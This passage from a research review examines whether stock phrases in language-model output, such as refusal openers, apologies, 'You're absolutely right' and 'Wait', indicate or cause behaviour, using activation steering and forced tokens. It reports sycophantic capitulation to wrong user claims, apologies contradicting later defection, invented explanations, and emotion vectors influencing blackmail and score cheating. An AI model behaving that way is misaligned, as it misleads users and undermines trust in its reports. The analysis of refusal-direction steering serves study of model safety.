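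To test whether the start of the reasoning affects the reply, the researchers forced the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to begin their reasoning with the word "Safety". The share of unsafe replies to harmful requests fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based one. Longer phrases, up to "Let's think about safety first.", were not consistently better. Adding the refusal direction at the first generated token, without forcing a word, reduced the rates to 15.0% and 7.4%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the collapse at the first token makes "an important causal contribution" to unsafe behaviour.

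The experiment shows that the first token can greatly change the outcome, even when a long chain of thought follows. It doesn't show that "Okay" is harmful, because "Safety" introduces a topic that the model then reasons about, and might have reduced unsafe replies just as much if the model normally began with a neutral word. Replacing "Okay" with "The" or "First" would better test what "Okay" does.

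The drop in the signal is also hard to interpret. At the first generated token, the ordinary model has typically written "I" and the reasoning model "Okay", so the measurement compares activations at two different words. The method for finding the refusal directions started from components that affect whether a model prefers "I" or "Sure", so a lower signal at "Okay" is less surprising. The Llama-based model's signal also dropped noticeably on harmless requests, which it had no reason to refuse. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change from reading a prompt to starting to reason.

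Yang and colleagues' proposed defence gives some support to the idea that position matters. They trained an artificial token to make the models safer when placed just before the reasoning. Unsafe replies fell to 4.8% in the Qwen-based model and 2.2% in the Llama-based one. When they trained such a token for the start of the user's prompt instead, the rates were 64.9% and 41.9%, higher than with no token. The models with the token before the reasoning also refused more harmless questions, and the Qwen-based model's refusal rate on these rose from 13.2% to 37.2%.

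### An opener as "a propensity, not a guarantee"

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) comes closest to separating the opener from the state that produces it. Kazei gave three aligned models, with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, 784 factual questions, many about events after their training data ended. A model that doesn't know the answer can decline or make one up. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, declined 147 and answered 402 wrongly. It usually declined with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

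Kazei trained a classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to distinguish questions that Qwen3 would decline from those it would answer wrongly. Unlike Howard and colleagues, Kazei controlled for the content of the prompt, by comparing this classifier with others that used only features of the question. The best of those was right 82.0% of the time, while the classifier that used activations was right 89.4% of the time. The gap was 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, which could be noise. So in two of the three models, the activations before the first word of the response contain information about the coming refusal that these controls could not get from the question.

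In Qwen3, much of that information seems to concern the opener. When Kazei converted the classifier's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of the word "as". He then pushed the activations along that direction once, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model continue normally. In a separate test, he left the activations alone and forced the first word. Each row of the table is based on 30 questions, and push sizes are relative to the length of the activation.

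| Normal outcome | Intervention | Replies with a refusal-like first word | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong answer | Push towards refusal (0.9) | 97% | 30% |
| Wrong answer | Forced "As" | 100% | 37% |
| Wrong answer | Forced "No" | 100% | 27% |
| Refusal | None | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Push away from refusal (0.3) | 23% | 40% |

Changing the model's internal state made almost every reply open like a refusal, but only 30% of the replies were refusals. Forcing the first word without changing the state had about the same effect. If changing the state had also made the model more inclined to refuse in some other way, it should have produced more refusals than forcing the first word did. Kazei describes the result as "consistent with complete mediation at the first token", where complete mediation means that the change in state affected refusals only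 by changing the first word.

The evidence for this is not strong, because the test used only 30 questions. The true refusal rate could plausibly be between 22% and 54% for the forced "As", and between 17% and 48% for the push, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect that bypassed the first word. The test also didn't force a neutral word for comparison, though pushes in random directions gave at most 13% refusals, which suggests that disruption alone doesn't explain the results.

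The replies that didn't refuse show why Kazei calls an opener "a propensity, not a guarantee". When he asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen3 named the wrong person. After a push towards refusal, it began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong person. "As" can begin either a refusal or an answer, much like the "I" in Gu and colleagues' defence. Llama 3.2 3B also followed refusal-like openers with wrong answers, without any intervention. It gave only 12 wrong answers to questions about recent events, and all 12 began like refusals. It would say it was not aware of something, then continue with "However" and make up an answer.

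The table also shows that the first word isn't the whole cause. Qwen3's replies to the 30 questions it normally declined all began with a refusal-like word and ended in a refusal. When Kazei forced "As" on 30 questions the model normally answered, only 11 replies ended in a refusal. The openers were similar, so most of the difference must come from the questions and the states they produced. After the push away from refusal, 12 of 30 replies were still refusals, but only 7 of the 30 began with a typical refusal opener, so at least 5 refusals began without one. Random pushes of the same strength left at least 29 of the 30 refusals intact.

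Kazei used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of patterns, to study Qwen3's refusals. A pattern linked to words such as "Sorry" and "Oops" was active in 97% of them, although the replies didn't contain those words. When he strengthened this pattern in 60 replies, none opened with an apology. A model can therefore represent something like an apology without writing one, and here the pattern's presence was not evidence that it caused the opener.

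It is unclear how far this applies to harmful requests. Kazei did not test whether the direction for declining a factual question is also the direction for refusing a harmful one. A model that is unsure of a fact may also be easier to redirect than one with extensive safety training.

### How both can be true

A refusal can be likely before the first word and still depend on that word. In the formula at the start of this section, the state s appears in both factors because it makes certain openers more likely and also affects how likely a refusal is after each one. For the same s, the probability of a refusal can still differ between openers.

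A moderate form of the objection is right. Before a model writes anything, its activations usually indicate whether it will refuse, and changing them can change the outcome. These activations also do more than select an opening phrase, since Qwen2.5-7B mostly still refused in other words when sampling led it away from its usual refusal phrases. A well-trained model may refuse an obviously harmful request after almost any ordinary opener.

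The evidence doesn't fit the stronger view that the opener makes no difference. Samples that started from the same state sometimes ended differently. The opener "Safety" greatly reduced unsafe replies in two reasoning models, and forcing Qwen3 to begin with "As" turned about a third of its wrong answers into refusals. Qi and colleagues' experiments with harmful openers also suggest that the opener affects what follows.

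The prompt leaves the model strongly inclined to refuse, and the first words usually follow that inclination but sometimes lead to a different outcome. "Decided beforehand" is therefore misleading if it means that the outcome is fixed. The first words probably matter most for borderline requests, where several openers are likely and the model's state doesn't strongly favour the same outcome after each of them.

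Researchers could test this by sorting harmful prompts by their internal refusal score, forcing the model to start its replies to each prompt with the same set of refusing, complying and neutral first words, and comparing the refusal rates. At a given score, the rates should differ between first words if the opener helps to make the decision, and be about the same if it only reports one. The size of any difference at each score would show where the first word matters most.

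## Apologies and agreement phrases when a model is challenged

When a user tells a model that it has made a mistake, the reply often begins "I apologize for the confusion" or "You're absolutely right". Most readers would expect the model to then change its answer. Counting replies can show whether the phrase is an indicator of change, meaning that a change usually follows it. Finding out whether the phrase helps cause the change is harder, and the main studies of apologies let the models choose their own words rather than controlling whether the phrase appeared.

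Early work recorded only whether the answer changed. In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (Laban and colleagues, 2024), a model answered a question and then received a challenge such as "Are you sure?" *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that experiment reversed their answers about 46% of the time and that accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The 2026 study itself recorded apologies separately from changes of answer.

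### Apologizing and keeping the answer

Alnasser and colleagues prepared 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each model answered every question once. The researchers then challenged that same answer in several ways, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and collected the next reply. They tested 2,310 combinations of question and challenge on each of 14 models, which produced 32,340 replies. The models ranged from open models with about 7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

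The models apologized in 32.7% of replies, and 58.7% of those replies kept the original claim. Of the replies without an apology, 68.1% kept it. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.09. Replies with an apology were therefore slightly more likely to change position, but most replies kept the claim with or without one.

Agreement phrases are not much more informative. The model apologized, praised the user or expressed agreement in 85.1% of replies and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. Yet 65.0% of all replies kept the original claim, 18.4% softened it, 15.1% dropped it and 1.5% replaced it with another. The study doesn't count "You're absolutely right" separately, but its examples include models that kept their answers after similar phrases and models that changed them. One model said the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and, when challenged, replied,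 "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." Another suggested common painkillers for frequent migraines. After a warning that this could cause harm, it wrote "You are absolutely right" and told the user to get a professional evaluation instead.

When a model apologized for its answer to a factual question, the answer was probably correct. Two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, checked the 980 initial answers to these questions and rated 95.5% and 96.6% of them correct. A manual check of 50 answers gave a similar result. Keeping the claim was therefore nearly always right for factual questions, but only about 27% of the replies were to such questions. Explanations and advice have no single correct answer, and softening a recommendation after a challenge may be sensible.

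The averages also combine models that behave very differently. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologized, they kept the claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B kept it in fewer than half of their apologetic replies. These differences largely reflect how often each model keeps its claims in general. Grok 4.1 and the Qwen models did so in 90% to 93% of all their replies, and Haiku, Llama and Gemma in 34% to 41%. Knowing which model is replying therefore helps predict the outcome much more than knowing whether it apologized. Capability doesn't explain the differences, since DeepSeek 7B dropped its claim in 40% of replies and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B in only 1.8%.

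The model is also a possible confounder, since models that give in easily may also apologize more. Pooling results across models could also hide a larger effect in one of them.

One of the 14 models, Llama 3.3 70B, also labelled all the replies, including its own. It agreed closely with a human coder on whether a reply contained an apology (kappa 0.94 on 320 replies). Agreement on what had happened to the claim was much lower (0.52), but two human coders agreed with each other about as poorly (0.54). Most of the difficulty was in judging how far a claim had changed. When the researchers merged the four outcomes into two, counting softened claims as kept and replaced ones as dropped, agreement between Llama and the human coder rose to 0.67.

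Such errors can make an association look weaker than it is. For example, if the judge mislabelled 15% of kept claims and 15% of changed ones, the measured gap of 9 percentage points would correspond to a true gap of about 13. But if the judge tended to treat an apology as a sign of concession, the measured gap would be too large.

One part of the study is closer to an experiment because the researchers chose how strongly to word each challenge. Apologies rose from 22.5% of replies after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones, but Alnasser and colleagues report no corresponding rise in changed claims. If apologizing made models much more likely to change their claims, that rate should have risen too. A small effect would be harder to detect, because even if each apology reduced the chance of keeping the claim by the full 9.4 points, 20 more apologies per 100 replies would mean only about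 two fewer kept claims. Stronger wording could also affect whether models keep their claims in other ways, perhaps by prompting some to defend them.

### Apologizing and cooperating

An apology can also suggest that the speaker will behave differently next time. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

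The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. Each copy then saw the other's decision and any message, and chose its next move. The study covered 8,640 game records from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. In 8,160 of these, apologizing carried no penalty. The following are some of the cooperation rates from those games, in cases where a model apologized only some of the time.

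| Model | Previous round | Cooperation after an apology | Cooperation without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only this copy defected | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both defected | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only the other copy defected | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Both defected | 0.49 | 0.94 |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate if Claude itself had defected, but a bad sign if the other copy had. For Mistral, an apology after mutual defection was a very bad sign. After defecting, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologized and then cooperated at rates of 0.96 or higher, so there were too few games without an apology for comparison. Whether an apology indicated more or less cooperation in these games therefore depended on the model and the situation.

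Some messages directly contradicted the model's next move. Mistral proposed cooperation in one game and then defected, as did the other copy. When it had no information about earlier rounds and the other copy had just defected, Mistral apologized in all 30 games, and all 30 ended in mutual defection. Some of these mismatches may not be broken promises. Claude sometimes suggested that both copies cooperate by choosing "Option A", which was the label for defection, so it may have confused the two options.

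In the remaining 480 games, a model that apologized could also take on some of the other copy's penalty points, but mutual cooperation didn't reliably follow when it did. After being the only one to defect, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 games and Gemini in 8 of 30, and both copies cooperated in all 37. Mistral took on points in all 30 of its games, but only one led to mutual cooperation. Claude reached mutual cooperation in 3 of the 14 games where it took on points and in 9 of the 16 where it only apologized.

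Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that none of these differences is evidence that apologizing affects cooperation, because the models chose when to apologize. The history given to the models is an obvious confounder. After its own defection, Claude apologized in about 70% of games if both copies had apologized in the round before, but in only 23% if it alone had. A record of mutual apologies could encourage cooperation directly, so games with apologies might have more cooperation even if the latest apology had no effect. After Claude's own defection, the difference went in the same direction with and without this history, so history probably doesn't explain all of it. But the games without history combined three sets of penalties, and Claude may both apologize and cooperate more under some than others.

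### How to assign apologies at random

The design of the game makes a proper experiment fairly easy. Each model chose its next move in response to a new prompt, which repeated the rules, the last round, and both copies' apologies and reasons. The model had no other memory of its earlier decision. Researchers could therefore decide at random whether to tell the model in the second prompt that it had apologized or that it hadn't, regardless of what it had chosen. This would work even with commercial models that don't allow forced openers.

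An apology in these games often comes with a proposal, such as "let's both choose Option B". The experiment should vary the two separately, using four versions of the second prompt: an apology with a proposal, an apology alone, a proposal alone, and a neutral message of similar length. The apologies could come from messages the same model wrote in the same situation, so that they seem natural. The other copy's message, the penalties and the history would stay the same in all four versions.

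If an apology raised cooperation from 0.41 to 0.73, about 35 games per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 10 percentage points, the same chance would take about 390 games per version. Either experiment would be feasible, since the original study ran 8,160 games without compensation.

The existing records contain a weak form of this experiment. When games have the same penalties, last round and history, any difference in cooperation beyond chance must come from the text of the second prompt. But that text also includes proposals, stated reasons and the other copy's message, and each combination was played only ten times.

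### Praise, agreement and a common cause

Apologies, compliments and concessions to the user can all look like parts of sycophancy, the term researchers use for excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. If a single process inside the model produced all three, an apology or compliment would be a useful sign that the model was conceding. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is such a process in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, mainly using Qwen3-30B, an open model.

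They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. Then

genuine agreement: y = c and c = y*

sycophantic agreement: y = c but c ≠ y*

If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. The researchers defined sycophantic praise separately, as exaggerated compliments such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the answer is right.

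They found a direction in the activations for each behaviour, much as Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 this had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout the network.

They then added or subtracted each direction while the model answered and measured how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

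| Model | Behaviour targeted | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The praise results are the most relevant to stock phrases. If compliments made a model more likely to accept a false claim, increasing praise should have increased sycophantic agreement. In Qwen3, increasing praise had almost no effect on either kind of agreement, and in Llama the effect was much smaller than the increase in praise. At least on easy questions, these models can praise a user without accepting the user's false claim.

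The two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the user's claim is true, so any internal signal of truth would help to tell them apart, which makes their separation less surprising. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Their praise examples were artificial, because the researchers added the compliments to the replies. They repeated the agreement tests on harder questions and longer conversations and found the same general pattern, but those tests contained no natural praise. "You're absolutely right" states agreement and is not praise in their sense, so the results for compliments may not apply to it.

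Two behaviours that can change separately may still have a common cause. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for such causes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, their company's own model. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting patterns emotion vectors.

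These vectors affect tone. The one for "desperate" makes words such as "urgent" more likely, and the one for "guilty" does the same for "shame". They also affect the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity with Elo, the system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half of the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

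Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence how often the model blackmails someone, cheats on a task's scoring or behaves sycophantically. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

A harsh challenge could therefore activate an internal pattern, something like the "guilty" vector, that makes both "I apologize" and a change of answer more likely. The apology would then predict the change without causing it, and banning the apology would not prevent the change. This is only a possibility, because the experiments on preferences did not involve apologies. Alnasser and colleagues also found only a weak association between apologies and changes of answer, which suggests that no common cause links the two strongly across their 14 models.

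### Whether "You're absolutely right" commits the model

An agreement phrase could make a model more likely to accept the user's correction, just as "I cannot" makes a refusal more likely. People who write "you're absolutely right" usually go on to accept what the other person said. If the phrase has the same effect on a model's output, a model that opens with it as a polite formula might then abandon a correct answer.

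The Berlin Wall reply shows that the phrase doesn't always have this effect, but it could still make a change more likely. None of the studies in this section forced a model to write or avoid "You're absolutely right" after a challenge, so the conjecture rests mainly on analogy with forced refusals and with the wrong "Yes" or "No" answers that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, provide some evidence about when models start to favour the user's view. They added a suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a wrong option, or attributed the option to a Stanford professor. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they then compared the raw scores, or logits, of two answers:

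ΔL = logit(answer given without the suggestion) − logit(suggested answer)

A negative ΔL means the model leans towards the suggestion. In the final layer, ΔL was already negative at the first output token, before the model had written any phrase of agreement. So the lean can start without an agreement phrase, although such a phrase might strengthen it.

The lean also changed as the models reasoned. It grew in some replies, reversed in others, and in others a model that had initially favoured its own answer moved to the user's. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning instead of being fixed by the prompt. They sorted the replies by final answer, so each group was bound to end on the side it did, and the more informative finding is that some groups began on the other side.

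Their results also show that models don't always continue in the direction of their earlier text. On questions with a correct answer, when a model gave reasoning and ended with the answer the user had suggested, the most common flaw was inconsistency. The reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the model then switched to the user's.

Models usually adopted a user's wrong suggestion less often when asked to reason before answering. When Qwen-2.5-7B had originally been correct, it switched to the wrong suggestion 38.3% of the time if it answered immediately and 8.2% if it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose with reasoning, from 8.1% to 17.2%. As with Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step instruction, this comparison can't separate the effect of delaying the answer from that of the extra computation.

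Inserting an apology or agreement phrase into a model's reply is an imperfect test of the phrase's effect, because the model may not treat the phrase as its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey placed an unrelated word in a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the internal pattern for that word to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often replied that it had meant to write the word, sometimes with an invented explanation.

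This suggests that a model doesn't always accept a word as its own just because the word appears in its reply, and that the model's earlier internal state also matters. A model forced to write "You're absolutely right" might similarly treat the phrase as a mistake and return to its original answer. But Lindsey tested this by asking the model directly about the word, not by letting it continue a reply.

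Resampling would avoid the problem of using text the model didn't write, but it only works if the replies vary. Alnasser and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, at which the models rarely changed their approach. When they reran 18 strong challenges five times on three small models, the label for whether the reply apologized was 96% to 99% stable. A higher temperature would increase variation, but it would also affect the rest of the reply.

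A good test would combine the two methods. Researchers could keep the question, the first answer and the challenge fixed, then compare forced agreement, a forced apology, several neutral openers such as "Let me check that", and replies in which the software blocks both phrases. They would need to include both correct and incorrect challenges. If the phrase commits the model to changing its answer, the model should do so more often in both cases.

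### How apologies affect users

An apology may affect the person who reads it even if it doesn't change the model's answer. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, a user pointed it out, and the chatbot apologized and corrected it. Participants chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added the cause, for instance that the chatbot hadn't accounted for the time zone of a restaurant booking. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the inconvenience to the user.

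Participants generally preferred the explanatory apologies. However, they favoured the empathic apology in a conversation where the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a research citation. The wording mattered to participants even though most of those who explained their views described chatbots as lacking emotions, consciousness or agency.

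This suggests that some apologies please readers more than others, but it doesn't show that apologizing is better than just correcting the mistake, because every version contained an apology. The explanatory version also gave readers extra information, which they might have valued without the "I'm sorry". Participants also judged a mistake that affected a fictional user, who was always satisfied in the end. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found robots more likeable when they apologized, and more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the problem.

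The type of mistake also affected trust. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it got the booking time wrong than after it made the biased suggestion or invented the citation.

Alnasser and colleagues raise the more serious concern that users may read an apology as a correction and accept an answer the model never reconsidered. Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment can't test this because the chatbot always fixed its mistake. A direct test would show people replies that include an apology but repeat the original claim, and the same replies without the apology, then ask them what claim each reply makes and whether they believe it. The Berlin Wall reply would be an easy case because the date is plainly unchanged. Readers might find it harder to notice an unchanged claim in a long answer about a medical or legal problem.

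## "Wait", "hmm" and filler tokens in reasoning

In the main studies of apologies, researchers did not control whether the model apologized. With reasoning markers such as "Wait" and "Hmm", they have done so, inserting them where a model was about to stop and banning them where it would normally have used them. This makes reasoning markers the best available test of whether models need their stock phrases. The experiments all used open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and most measured accuracy on mathematics problems.

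### Signs of the answer at "Hmm" and "Wait"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for points in a solution where a model's activations suddenly contain more information about the correct answer. They studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained to imitate its written reasoning.

At each token, the researchers compared the model's activations with those it produces when it reads the correct answer. They estimated the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A token t counts as a peak if its mutual information mₜ is unusually high for that solution:

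mₜ > Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the tokens in the solution have values below Q₁, and three quarters have values below Q₃. If Q₁ is 1 and Q₃ is 3, only values above 6 count as peaks. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks. When Qian and colleagues converted the activations at the peaks into words, "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" were among the most common words.

They also give a theoretical reason why peaks might matter:

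error rate ≤ ½ · (H − I)

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and I is the information that all the activations together provide about the answer. If four answers are equally likely, H is 2 bits, and if the activations provide 1.5 bits, the error rate is at most 25%. Peaks could help by raising I.

However, the term I includes only new information, so ten peaks with the same information add no more than one. The bound also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its activations. Finally, the activations at a peak are the ones the model uses to choose "Wait", so the information is present before the word enters the text. A peak is therefore evidence that the word has an indicator role, but not that it causes anything.

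To test whether these words affect accuracy, Qian and colleagues banned the model from using them. Accuracy on several mathematics tests fell considerably, whereas banning the same number of randomly chosen tokens made little difference. That comparison is fair only if the random tokens were about as common as "So" and "Wait". Most of a model's vocabulary rarely appears in a mathematics solution, and banning words the model wasn't going to use would do little harm. The drop in accuracy also isn't evidence about hesitation alone, because some of the banned words, like "So", usually introduce a conclusion.

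### Adding "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" to a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written reasoning from a Gemini model. When the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to end its reasoning, their software could block the end marker and insert "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the inserted "Wait" it reread the question, counted again and found three.

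With this method, the model solved 17 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, up from 15 (57%, up from 50%). The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait". The researchers also compared different words, blocking the end marker twice for each. MATH500 has 500 competition problems and GPQA Diamond has 198 advanced science questions.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
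|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| End blocked, no word added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| End blocked, "Alternatively" added | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| End blocked, "Hmm" added | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| End blocked, "Wait" added | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" did better than "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, so the exact word hardly matters, but having some word seems to. Across the three tests, which total 728 questions, the model gave 24 more correct answers with "Wait" than when it had to continue without a word, but only five more than when it stopped normally. Most of the apparent benefit of "Wait" therefore comes from avoiding the harm of making the model continue without a word.

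Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, checked how often adding "Wait" changed the answers of four other models on AIME 2024. Wu added the word twice and averaged the results over three runs, or two for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after one "Wait" | Correct after two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
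| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer in 27 of 90 attempts after the first "Wait" but gained only one correct answer overall. Either most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, or the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The distilled reasoning model changed its answer in only one of 90 attempts. It had already written a long solution, probably with many uses of "Wait", so it had little left to correct when another was added.

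Often the models only appeared to check their work. Wu describes replies that begin with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then give the same solution again. After the second "Wait", 86.7% of DeepSeek-V3's replies repeated its previous one word for word, and 70% of its answers were wrong. Most of the repeats therefore can't have been checks that correctly found no mistake. Even if every reply that wasn't a repeat was wrong, about two thirds of the repeats must have been wrong too.

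Adding "Wait" more times could also undo a correction. With one "Wait", s1-32B solved a problem it otherwise got wrong, but with two it solved a different problem and got the first one wrong again. With more than four, its accuracy went up and down. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell when to stop adding the word.

A newer experiment, in *Budget Internalization* (2026), used a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to reason within about 4,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" up to four times lengthened its solutions by about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens on average. The experiment allowed up to 64,000 tokens in total, but accuracy stopped improving once the limit reached 16,000 on AIME and GPQA Diamond and 32,000 on a programming test.

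### Banning the words

Two studies from June 2025 took the words away. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, call their method NoWait. It blocks every form of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "maybe", "check", "verify" and "again". They tested three reasoning models on AIME and on AMC 2023, an easier competition, with these results:

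| Model | Test | Correct, normal | Correct, words banned | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 | 11,185 |
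| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

Solutions became 13% to 31% shorter. Accuracy rose in five rows and fell in four, and no AIME score changed by much more than one problem in 30. These three models can evidently do competition mathematics without the banned words.

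Other models did worse without them. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual test, while its output became 60% shorter. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, whereas the smaller ones learned by distillation and may depend more on the wording they imitated. They may be right, but the models also differ in size, so the test can't show whether training or size is responsible.

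The other study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested one small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The study banned "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 43.9% without the ban and 44.0% with it, while average output length fell from 6,105 tokens to 4,234.

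This is a distilled model, so by Wang and colleagues' account its accuracy should have fallen. The length limit may explain why it didn't. Ding and colleagues cut replies off at 8,192 tokens, compared with 32,768 in the NoWait tests. On the two AIME tests, the model's normal replies averaged more than 7,200 tokens, so many were probably cut off before giving an answer. A ban that shortens replies would then raise accuracy on some problems by letting the model finish, which could hide a loss on others.

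Their analysis of failures fits this explanation. Excessive reflection and cut-off replies accounted for 86% of failures without the ban and 37% with it. Other failures therefore rose from 14% of the total to 63%. Accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed (79.2% against 77.7%), and if the total number of failures also stayed about the same, these other failures became more common. Some may be hard problems on which the model used to reach the length limit and now finishes with a wrong answer. On others, the model may have needed to reconsider and no longer did. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would help to distinguish the two.

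Ding and colleagues also found that the wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as the right ones. This may be because hard problems lead to both, as with the similar figures for DeepSeek-R1 earlier. In another experiment, they inserted one "wait" into each of 100 solutions that contained none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. The starting probability in such solutions was presumably very low, so the rise could be from 0.01% to 1%, for example. Still, the word clearly affects what the model writes next, even if it has little effect on the answer.

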